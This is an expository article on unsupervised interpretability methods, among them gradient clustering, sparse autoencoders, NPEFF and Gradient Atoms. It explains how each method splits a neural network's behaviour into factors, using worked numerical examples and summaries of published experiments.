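# Unsupervised methods for decomposing neural network behaviour into factors

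## What it means to split a network's behaviour into factors

Unsupervised decomposition is a branch of neural network interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods take a trained network and a large set of inputs and return a list of parts that nobody specified beforehand. Each part should account for how the network handles some group of those inputs. Three families of methods attempt this: clustering of gradients, sparse autoencoders, and non-negative factorisation of per-example Fisher matrices (NPEFF). They differ in what they measure on each input and in whether they allow one output to have several causes inside the network.

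### A question that two topics fit

Yahoo Answers Topics is a collection of questions from an online forum, each labelled with one of ten topics. A parent's question about finding a good ballet school for a toddler in San Diego could reasonably be labelled either Education & Reference or Family & Relationships. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel ran SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on 100,000 of these questions. Each prompt contained a question, the list of ten topics and a request to choose one.

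The network's output for such a prompt is a probability distribution over the possible answers. Researchers write it $p_\theta(y|x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ an answer, and $\theta$ the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In its last step the network computes a score for each answer, the logit $z_y$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y|x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

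A language model normally produces a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Matena and Raffel kept only the logits for the first token of each of the ten labels.

Some invented numbers show why the top answer is a poor guide to what happened inside. Let Education have a logit of 2, Family 1.5, and each of the other eight topics −2. Softmax then gives Education 57 per cent and Family 35 per cent, and the rest share 8 per cent. Now suppose that the Family logit is high only because of some processing that the word "toddler" sets off, and that someone disables this processing, so that Family drops to −2 with the others. Education rises to 86 per cent. The network still answers "Education", yet its distribution has changed a good deal. The usual measure of such a change is the KL divergence between the old distribution $p$ and the new one $q$,

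$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and comes to about 0.8 here.

### One factor or several

The processing that "toddler" sets off is a *factor*, meaning a part of the network's processing that matters for a group of examples and can act together with other parts on one example. Matena and Raffel add that the examples in the group typically have a theme that a person can recognise. A *component* is a method's estimate of a factor. A component may not correspond to any factor, because a clustering algorithm set to find 500 clusters will return 500 whatever the network is like.

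A network can have factors only if it does different things on different inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and note that nobody could otherwise separate a network into functional units. They also describe how a part can have no further effect on the output for a given input. For example, a neuron may output zero, or a weight matrix may respond only to directions absent from the activations passing through it.

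A prediction is *monogenic* if it results from one factor and *polygenic* if it results from several at once. The terms come from genetics, where a single gene determines cystic fibrosis but many genes contribute to other traits. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied them to neural networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, which tries to explain why larger language models predict text better. They hypothesised that networks learn discrete skills and that larger networks learn more of them. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, on about ten million tokens. They did this for each model in the Pythia family, which ranges from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). On some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one model size, as it should if the prediction depends on one skill.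 More typically it fell at several sizes, so they infer that most tokens are polygenic, to varying degrees.

That inference is indirect because it assumes that a larger model has the smaller model's skills plus some new ones. Michaud and colleagues concede that learning may have no such discrete units, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, which repeated training runs at each size would help to rule out. The ballet question also supports the conclusion, since Matena and Raffel argue that an ambiguous input should involve at least one factor for each plausible answer. Matena and Raffel use "polygenic" a little more broadly, though. In Michaud and colleagues' model, each extra skill lowers the loss on the correct token, whereas in the ballet case the factors favour different answers, and one may be outweighed.

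### Topics, information and computation

A factor is a part of the network's computation that affects its output. A method that returns a tidy group of examples may have found a factor, but it may instead have found only a topic in the data or some information present in the network.

A program could group questions about schools by comparing their wording, without running SmolLM2, so the grouping would not tell us anything about the network. A network's own groupings need not follow topics. The ballet question is among the five highest-ranking examples for one of Matena and Raffel's NPEFF components. The others are about private schools in the Bronx that are not Catholic, Valentine poems for moms, the meaning of St Patrick's Day, and the singer of a Christian song. None of the ten topics covers that group. The network may process these examples in a similar way despite their different topics,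 or the component may combine unrelated behaviours. We can't tell which from the list alone.

A network carries information about its input in its *activations*, the vectors of numbers it holds at each layer and position while processing that input. Researchers often study what an activation contains by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some labelled property from it. A successful probe shows that the property can be extracted from the activation, but the network may not use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right candidate with 74 per cent accuracy, 37 times the rate of chance, on trials where the language model had picked the wrong one. Activations can also affect a network's output when probes recover little from them. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count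 objects, probes recovered little about the count from certain middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping activations had no effect on the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from an activation and what affects the model's output. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter language model, to judge statements true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly, and took an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each unit of the autoencoder, with its direction, is called a *latent*. They ranked the latents by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the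 model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing latents that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The 27 per cent is partly explained by how those latents were chosen, since sensitivity of the output was one of the criteria. The 6 per cent is more informative, because it shows that most of what the probe relied on had little to do with the model's answers.

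In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information. As Bushnaq and colleagues stress, the parameters and nonlinearities perform the computation by operating on activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats the information in activations and the mechanisms in parameters as complementary, and decomposes both together.

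### Two choices that separate the methods

Each method has to settle what to record for every example, and then how to split the records into components.

An activation is the easiest record of a network's behaviour to collect. In SmolLM2, it is a vector of 960 numbers. Matena and Raffel object that activations capture what information is present at one place in the model but capture the computation poorly.

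A *gradient* is a vector with one entry per parameter, each measuring how a small change in that parameter would change a chosen output quantity, such as the log-probability of one answer. If a part of the network plays no role on an example, its entries should be near zero, so two examples that rely on the same part should have similar gradients. Michaud and colleagues call gradient similarity a crude proxy for shared mechanism. Part of the reason is that a gradient describes only small changes, whereas disabling a whole part of the network is a large one. A gradient also covers only the chosen quantity. In the ballet case, if a parameter change moved probability from Family to Entertainment but left Education at 57 per cent, the gradient for "Education" would not reflect it.

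The *per-example Fisher matrix* does capture it. It measures how far, in KL divergence, small parameter changes would shift the network's whole output distribution on one example. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, or about $10^{17}$ entries for SmolLM2, so nobody writes it out in full.

The simplest rule puts each example into exactly one group. This treats every prediction as monogenic, an assumption that Michaud and colleagues themselves call "likely unrealistic". Other methods write each record as a sum of shared pieces, so that one example can draw on several. In a sparse autoencoder the pieces are directions, and only a few may be active at once. In NPEFF they are *rank-1 matrices*, which have the form $hh^\top$ for a single vector $h$. For a parameter change $\delta$, such a matrix gives $\delta^\top hh^\top\delta = (h\cdot\delta)^2$, so it represents sensitivity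 to parameter changes along $h$ and none to changes orthogonal to it. NPEFF adds these matrices with non-negative coefficients, so one component's sensitivity never cancels another's.

The simple baseline is singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra method. The records form the rows of a matrix $M$, which SVD factors as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. We then keep the directions in $V$ with the largest singular values, along which the records are largest overall. The directions are always at right angles, and the coefficients can have either sign. SVD cannot produce more directions than the records have dimensions, so Matena and Raffel had to stop at 960 components when they applied it to SmolLM2's activations, while the other methods had 2,048.

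| Method | Record for each example | How the records are split | Components per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | Gradient for one answer | One group each | Exactly one |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activation | Sparse sum of dictionary directions | A few |
| NPEFF | Per-example Fisher matrix | Non-negative sum of rank-1 matrices | Any number |
| G-NPEFF | Gradient for the predicted answer, as a rank-1 matrix | Non-negative sum of rank-1 matrices | Any number |
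| SVD (baseline) | Gradient or activation | Signed sum of directions at right angles | Any number |

G-NPEFF is a variant of NPEFF that takes less compute. In Matena and Raffel's experiments, it uses the same gradients as gradient clustering and the same splitting method as NPEFF. A difference in results between G-NPEFF and clustering therefore comes from the splitting method, and a difference between G-NPEFF and NPEFF comes from the record being split. Sparse autoencoders differ from NPEFF in both ways, and the table includes no method in between, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to either choice alone.

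### Why leave the behaviours open

"Unsupervised" rules out two popular kinds of work. One is training probes, which requires somebody to first name a concept and label examples of it. The other is searching for *circuits*, subnetworks responsible for a behaviour that researchers have picked, such as deciding which of two numbers is greater. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) object that a probe can find only concepts somebody was already looking for. They make a related complaint that circuits researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish tasks that take concepts as inputs from tasks that produce them as outputs.

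The worry is that networks solve problems in ways nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock-like cycle using Fourier transforms, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect, and image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Peng and colleagues describe how a language model added 36 and 59. One of its latents stood for a sum of roughly 40 and 50, another for a final digit of 5, and the two combined to give 95. A researcher listing candidate skills beforehand would probably have listed carrying the one instead.

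Methods that leave the behaviours open can be worse at detecting known concepts. Peng and colleagues report that simple supervised baselines have often beaten sparse autoencoders at this task. People also still choose the inputs, the number of components and, in the Yahoo case, the ten answers that count as output. Because those answers are topic labels, a factor that affects only how SmolLM2 would phrase a reply cannot show up in the distribution over them.

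### Judging a list when nobody has the true one

For almost any network of interest, no one knows what the right list of factors would be. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, which is what sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover. Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that the existence of "ground truth" mechanisms in networks larger than toy models is itself an assumption.

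So researchers use substitutes. They plant features in synthetic activations and check whether a method recovers them, or they build small networks by hand so that they know how they work. On real networks, they compare components with human labels, or disrupt a component and measure which outputs change. They also rerun a method from a different random start and compare the results, and ask people whether a component's top examples, those with the highest coefficients, share a theme. This last check is the most natural but among the weakest on its own. Sharkey and colleagues warn that top examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

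## Grouping examples by their gradients

Gradient clustering puts each example in one group, in the hope that examples in the same group use the same mechanism inside the network. Michaud and colleagues built their version, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), to test their theory of discrete skills. The theory explains some of the method's unusual design choices, so we describe it first.

### Skills as quanta

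In the theory, a *quantum* is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or performs some other basic skill. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained networks should acquire them in the same order, the most useful first. The theory also assumes that the $k$-th quantum helps on a fraction $p_k$ of tokens that follows a power law:

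$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Suppose each token needs one quantum, and having it lowers the loss on that token by a fixed amount. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has higher loss only on tokens that need a later one. The fraction of such tokens is the sum of $p_k$ over all $k > n$, which is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the number of quanta grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss above its minimum falls as a power of network size. Researchers observe such smooth curves, which on this account would be averages over many abrupt improvements.

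So a list of a real network's quanta would be useful, partly because researchers could check whether the quanta's frequencies follow the power law. QDG is an attempt to produce that list.

### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens, each with its preceding text, from the test set of The Pile, a large text collection. They kept only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability above 90 per cent. They reasoned that a model which can't predict a token may have no mechanism for predicting it, and so nothing to group. They also suspected that tokens with very low loss are more likely to be monogenic.

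They also removed tokens that completed a three-token sequence already in the context, which a model can predict by copying. Such tokens are very common, and in early experiments QDG did not reliably group them together. This counts slightly against the method, since copying is one of the few language-model skills researchers had already studied in detail.

For each remaining token $y_i$ with context $x_i$, they computed the gradient of the loss,

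$$g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

They used only the parameters in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform it at each position. They left out the embedding parameters, whose gradients may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation between them.

The next step is to divide each gradient by its length. The derivative of the softmax function shows why this matters:

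$$-\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta \log p_y = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla_\theta z_y - \nabla_\theta z_k).$$

The weights $p_k$ add up to $1 - p_y$, so, all else equal, a prediction made with 99 per cent probability has a gradient a tenth as long as one made with 90 per cent, even if the same parameters matter for both. Normalising the gradients removes this difference in length and keeps their direction.

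The dot product of two normalised gradients is the cosine of the angle between them. QDG computes it for every pair, which gives a matrix $C$ with 10,000 rows and columns, and converts each entry to an angular similarity:

$$\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(C_{ij})}{\pi}.$$

The similarity score is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. A cosine of 0.3 becomes about 0.6, so a moderately related pair scores only slightly higher than an unrelated one.

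Finally, *spectral clustering* treats the similarities as strengths of links between examples and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the outside. It computes the main eigenvectors of the rescaled similarity matrix, which give each example a short list of coordinates that place tightly linked examples close together. The *k-means* algorithm then groups these points. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps. The example clusters that Michaud and colleagues published come from a run with 400 clusters, although they say it is unclear beforehand how many to use.

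### What the clusters contained

Many of the clusters, though not all, showed some coherent behaviour. In most clusters the predicted token was the same throughout, but Michaud and colleagues read the examples and found that they usually shared a reason for that token too. In one cluster, the model continued numbered sequences, so the correct tokens were various numbers.

They also tried QDG on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, with a looser loss threshold of 1 bit (a probability above one half for the correct token). One cluster held "time" after "Once upon a". Another held commas after opening phrases such as "A few moments later". A third held nouns that the story had already mentioned, among them "sunflower" and "wagon".

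The clusters with a single repeated token are weak evidence for the method, because sorting examples by their next token, without looking at the network, would also group the "Once upon a time" examples together. The number sequences and repeated nouns are better evidence, because those examples share a rule rather than an output. Even so, a person picked these clusters and judged them by reading the examples.

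The power law allows a test that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the clusters. The losses of the six smaller Pythia models give $\alpha \approx 0.083$, so cluster sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. Michaud and colleagues ran the clustering with many different numbers of clusters and measured about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same procedure gave about −1.1 on a toy network with a known exponent of −1.4. The measurement is compatible with the theory, but also with quite a few other exponents. The filter may also distort the comparison, because the skills behind confident predictions may not have the same frequencies as skills in general.

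### More examples, shorter gradients

QDG takes a lot of computation and memory. Ten thousand gradients with 19 million entries each contain 190 billion numbers in total, and the similarity matrix grows with the square of the number of examples. Michaud and colleagues needed a few hours on one large graphics processor to compute the matrix. They describe their method as "neither very principled nor scalable".

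Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, scaled it up to 100,000 tokens on the same Pythia model. Spectral clustering was intractable at that size, so they ran k-means on the gradients directly, after compressing each one to 30,000 numbers with a *random projection*. This multiplies the gradient $g$ by a random matrix $R$ whose entries are mostly zero and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. An entry is non-zero with probability 32/30,000, so each parameter contributes to about 32 of the 30,000 numbers. For two gradients $g$ and $g'$,

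$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Rg)\cdot(Rg')\right] = 32\; g\cdot g',$$

because the products of different parameters have random signs and average out to zero. The factor of 32 is the same for all pairs and cancels in the cosine. For gradients spread over many parameters, the typical error in a cosine is around $1/\sqrt{30{,}000}$, or 0.006.

Marks and colleagues also clustered other records, including activations, sparse autoencoder latents and estimates of how much each latent affected the prediction. They then searched for the circuit of latents behind each cluster's predictions, which QDG does not do. Two of their published clusters had looked like single mechanisms, but each circuit contained several.

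One cluster contained predictions of the word "to" before a verb. The model had one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to". The other cluster contained number sequences, for which the model combined general latents for counting upwards with narrow latents that detect a repeated pattern around one particular number.

These look like different problems. The two "to" mechanisms mostly seem to act in different sentences, so a finer clustering might separate them. In the number sequences, several latents combine to produce one prediction, so adding clusters would not help. Since Marks and colleagues clustered on several kinds of record, both cases are evidence against assigning each example to a single group, not against parameter gradients in particular.

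Matena and Raffel use k-means on gradients as a baseline for NPEFF. They take the gradient of the log-probability of the model's own top answer, so they need no correct labels. They scale this gradient to unit length and, for the Yahoo questions, project it to 16,192 numbers. They also drop the confidence filter, which they think biases the method towards simple linguistic behaviours. In the invented example, the filter would have excluded the ballet question because its top answer had a probability of only 57 per cent. Dropping the filter is reasonable for studying ambiguous inputs, but it means the baseline includes the examples that Michaud and colleagues thought least suitable.

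Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *GradientSpace* that random projections lose information, so they cluster gradients at full length. They can do this because they compute gradients only for the parameters of a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. They process the gradients in a stream instead of storing them all, then train one adapter per cluster and a router that chooses an adapter for each new prompt. Their system performed 4.2 per cent better on average than an earlier one that clustered projected gradients. But the earlier system also combined several adapters for each prompt, so the gain may have little to do with projection.

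Sridharan and colleagues found little correlation between the similarity of two examples' gradients and the similarity of their meanings, so gradients contain something other than topic. It is less clear that this is a shared mechanism. The researchers aimed to group examples that push the parameters in compatible directions during training, and examples could do that without sharing a mechanism.

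### Whether skills come apart

Similar gradients are a better sign of a shared mechanism if different skills occupy different parts of the network. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies whether skills are separated in this way.

The researchers trained small networks on strings of bits. Some bits are switches, each assigned to its own small set of the remaining bits, and the network must compute whether the number of ones in that set is odd or even. If several switches are on, it must do this for their sets combined. One network learned two such combined skills, along with the simple skills that each one uses. The researchers then removed as many of the neurons least important to the first combined skill as they could while still being able to restore that skill with a little retraining. Often they could also recover some of the second skill. How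 entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks they could be separated cleanly.

They found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, which they tried to shrink while keeping its ability to predict Python code. Removing the parts that scored as least important for Python worked no better than removing parts at random, once they had retrained the model for a while. They concede that their selection method was simple and that a better one might succeed.

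Gradient clustering could still separate two skills that share every neuron. A gradient has a separate entry for each weight, so if the skills depend on different combinations of weights, their gradients could be at right angles. Another result in the same paper is a more serious problem for the method. None of 40 networks learned a skill that combined four simple ones when trained on that skill alone, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included examples of the simple skills. The researchers' explanation is that the network computes the simple answers first and then combines them. If so, an example of the combined skill uses at least five pieces of processing, and it isn't obvious which single group it should go in.

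### One probability and one group

The ballet question shows what the method leaves out. With Education at 57 per cent and Family at 35, the softmax derivative shows that the gradient for "Education" is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{Edu}} \approx 0.43\,\nabla_\theta z_{\text{Edu}} - 0.35\,\nabla_\theta z_{\text{Fam}} - 0.01 \sum_{\text{others}} \nabla_\theta z_k.$$

The processing behind Family does affect the gradient, because raising Family's probability lowers Education's. But the gradient combines this processing with the processing behind Education in one vector, and we can't tell from that vector alone which part belongs to which factor. Processing that matters only for how the other eight topics compare with each other has almost no effect on the gradient.

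Comparing this gradient with many others, some involving only Education factors and some only Family factors, could separate the two parts. Clustering instead assigns the gradient to the nearest group and discards the rest of the vector. Because each gradient is taken of a single log-probability, the groups tend to follow the predicted class.

A method can use gradients without assigning each example to a single group, as G-NPEFF does. Skierś, Trzciński and Deja (2026) apply a version of this idea to diffusion models, which generate images, in *ELROND*. They differentiate with respect to the encoded prompt rather than the parameters, and split the gradients into directions with either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD. They report that some directions have no clear interpretation.

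### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) decomposes parameter gradients in Gemma-3 4B, an instruction-following language model with about four billion parameters, fine-tuned through a LoRA adapter with 2.2 million parameters. The data are the 5,000 instruction–response pairs used in the fine-tuning, which include arithmetic, grammar correction, coding and creative writing. Each pair, or document, gives one gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's parameters. A record therefore covers a whole document, rather than one token as in QDG.

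Rosser first corrects for curvature. Gradients are much larger in directions where a small parameter change alters the loss a lot, so those directions would otherwise dominate any decomposition. Rosser uses a technique called EKFAC to approximate the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the whole dataset's Fisher matrix. Each eigenvalue is roughly the average squared size of the gradients along its eigenvector. Rosser keeps the top 50 eigenvectors for each of the adapter's 136 matrices and divides each gradient's component along an eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue. For example, gradients are typically ten times as large along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 as along one with eigenvalue 1, and the division puts them on the same scale. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document, which Rosser scales to a unit vector $\hat g_i$.

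Sparse dictionary learning then looks for 500 directions $d_j$, the *atoms*, and coefficients $a_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\hat g_i - \sum_{j=1}^{500} a_{ij}\, d_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |a_{ij}|.$$

The second term penalises non-zero coefficients, so each document should use only a few atoms. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the median atom was active on about half of all documents and mixed unrelated patterns. With $\lambda = 1$, every coefficient was zero. Rosser chose $\lambda = 0.1$, which made the median atom active on about 100 documents. If that is typical, each document uses roughly ten atoms, whereas clustering assigns it to exactly one group.

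Rosser measures an atom's *coherence* as the average pairwise cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents on which it is most active. Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. The atom for short factual questions scored highest, at 0.725. The other four were for correcting grammar, answering yes or no, doing simple sums and sorting items into several categories, with scores from 0.67 down to 0.61. These are types of task rather than subjects such as science or history. The top 50 atoms included three for grammar correction and five for code.

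Rosser regards most of the remaining atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures, which may be too harsh on some of them. The atoms come from corrected gradients, but the coherence score uses uncorrected ones, in which the high-curvature directions dominate. A set of documents could therefore have similar corrected gradients and still get a low coherence score.

Rosser also tested whether atoms can steer the model. Each of five chosen atoms was converted back into a direction in parameter space. Because an atom's sign is arbitrary, Rosser tried both adding this direction to the adapter's weights and subtracting it, at five strengths. Rosser tested each atom on 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and used a simple text pattern to detect whether it occurred.

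| Behaviour | Coherence | Unmodified model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent is strong evidence that the atom is related to bullets. The smaller rises are weaker evidence, because each is the best result from ten settings, and with 100 questions chance alone can move a rate by several points.

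The falls are also hard to interpret because a badly damaged model produces few lists or yes/no answers anyway, and Rosser notes that the yes/no atom made the model incoherent at high strength. Random directions of the same length would be a useful control. Rosser suggests that suppressing a behaviour is easier than amplifying it because suppression only requires disrupting one pathway. Rosser also writes that all five atoms suppressed their behaviour to near zero, but code blocks fell only to 28 per cent.

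Coherence did not predict how well an atom could steer. The bullet atom had one of the two lowest coherence scores in the table, yet steering with it produced by far the largest rise. A coherence threshold might therefore discard useful atoms and undercount how many of the 500 are real.

Rosser lists other limits: the text patterns detect surface formatting, the projection discards information, and 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours. The gradients also cover only the adapter's 2.2 million parameters, so an atom describes a direction in which fine-tuning documents push those parameters. Most of the processing that produces a bulleted list may happen in the four billion parameters that stayed fixed.

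## Sparse autoencoders on activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on activations, which a network computes whenever it processes an input, so it doesn't need the network's gradients. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually contains many more directions than the activation has dimensions. This makes sense only if networks store information in roughly that form.

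### More features than dimensions

In the SAE literature, a *feature* is usually a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents as a direction in its activations. It differs from a factor, which is a part of the processing. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the activation is

$$v = \sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

An $n$-dimensional space can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can have grows exponentially with $n$. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

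Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

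The drawback of overlapping directions is *interference*, where one active feature makes others look slightly active too. If few features are active at once, the interference is usually small, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can filter out some of it.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Some information may also not fit an SAE's dictionary of individual directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses evidence that language models represent days and months as circles in a plane, although correlated one-dimensional features could also produce a circle. An SAE would have to approximate a circle with several separate directions.

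### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give the standard version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\, s + b.$$

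The vector $s$ has one entry per latent, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\|v - \hat v\|_2^2 + \lambda \|s\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' strengths, so minimising it pushes most of them to zero. Rosser used nearly the same objective on gradients, but fitted the coefficients as part of the minimisation, whereas an SAE computes them in one step with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

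That shortcut has a cost, which we can see by working an example. Take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the SAE has found these directions and uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, with all offsets at zero. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns $2w_1 = (2, 0)$, the original activation.

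If feature 2 is also present with strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The first latent is then 1.5 instead of 2, and the other two are zero, so the encoder misses feature 2. Other encoder weights could recover this pair of features, but no weights work for all three pairs, because the three directions add up to zero. If all three features are equally strong, the activation is zero, so this case can't be distinguished from one where no feature is present.

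A slower procedure that searched for the sparsest combination would recover the strengths 2 and 1. Shi and colleagues report an argument for skipping the search, which is that later layers of the network may not be able to use information that takes a search to extract. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The L1 penalty adds an error of its own. With feature 1 alone at strength 2 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss for a latent value $s_1$ is $(2 - s_1)^2 + 0.2\,s_1$, which is smallest at 1.9. The penalty shrinks every active latent in this way. It also controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so researchers have to tune $\lambda$ by trial and error. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents:

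$$s = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \|v - \hat v\|_2^2.$$

With the same number of active latents, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than L1 SAEs, and the difference grew with SAE size.

Later designs mostly change the rule for which latents stay active. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of examples, so some examples can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold. Matryoshka SAEs train each of several nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, so that general latents keep their meaning when narrower ones are available.

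A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the latents are the network's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time, by covering the space densely with directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that zero loss is possible without recovering a single true feature. In an experiment for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted features of widely varying frequency in synthetic data, and three of four SAE designs recovered under a tenth of them.

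### What a latent is evidence of

If a latent is active on French text and almost nowhere else, the activation at that layer and position carries information about the language. The network may still make little use of that information, as with Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe, and the SAE's loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activation.

The information doesn't have to come from training. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that in suitable random one-layer networks with yes/no inputs, for any two inputs, a linear readout can tell whether both are true. So a latent that stands for a combination of two properties could reflect a by-product of random weights.

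SAEs can also miss information that the network uses. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations. GPT-4's loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the rise in loss with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues consider that measure too lenient, because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

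Even a complete and accurate dictionary for one layer would list intermediate results rather than the steps between them. In the 36 plus 59 example, one latent represents the approximate sum and another represents the final digit, but neither represents the step that combines them. A factor that spans several layers may therefore have no latent of its own.

Conversely, one piece of information can take up many latents. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, so a direction written by an early layer persists until a later one cancels it. SAEs trained on different layers therefore learn the same direction repeatedly. Shi and colleagues describe a seven-step chain of this kind, which researchers shortened by using latents that span several layers.

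### Bringing the output into training

Several methods train SAEs so that the latents depend on how the network uses an activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) worry that ordinary SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, they insert the reconstruction $\hat v$ into the network and run the remaining layers. They minimise the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions, rather than the reconstruction error. An error in a direction that doesn't affect the output then adds nothing to this loss, however large the error is.

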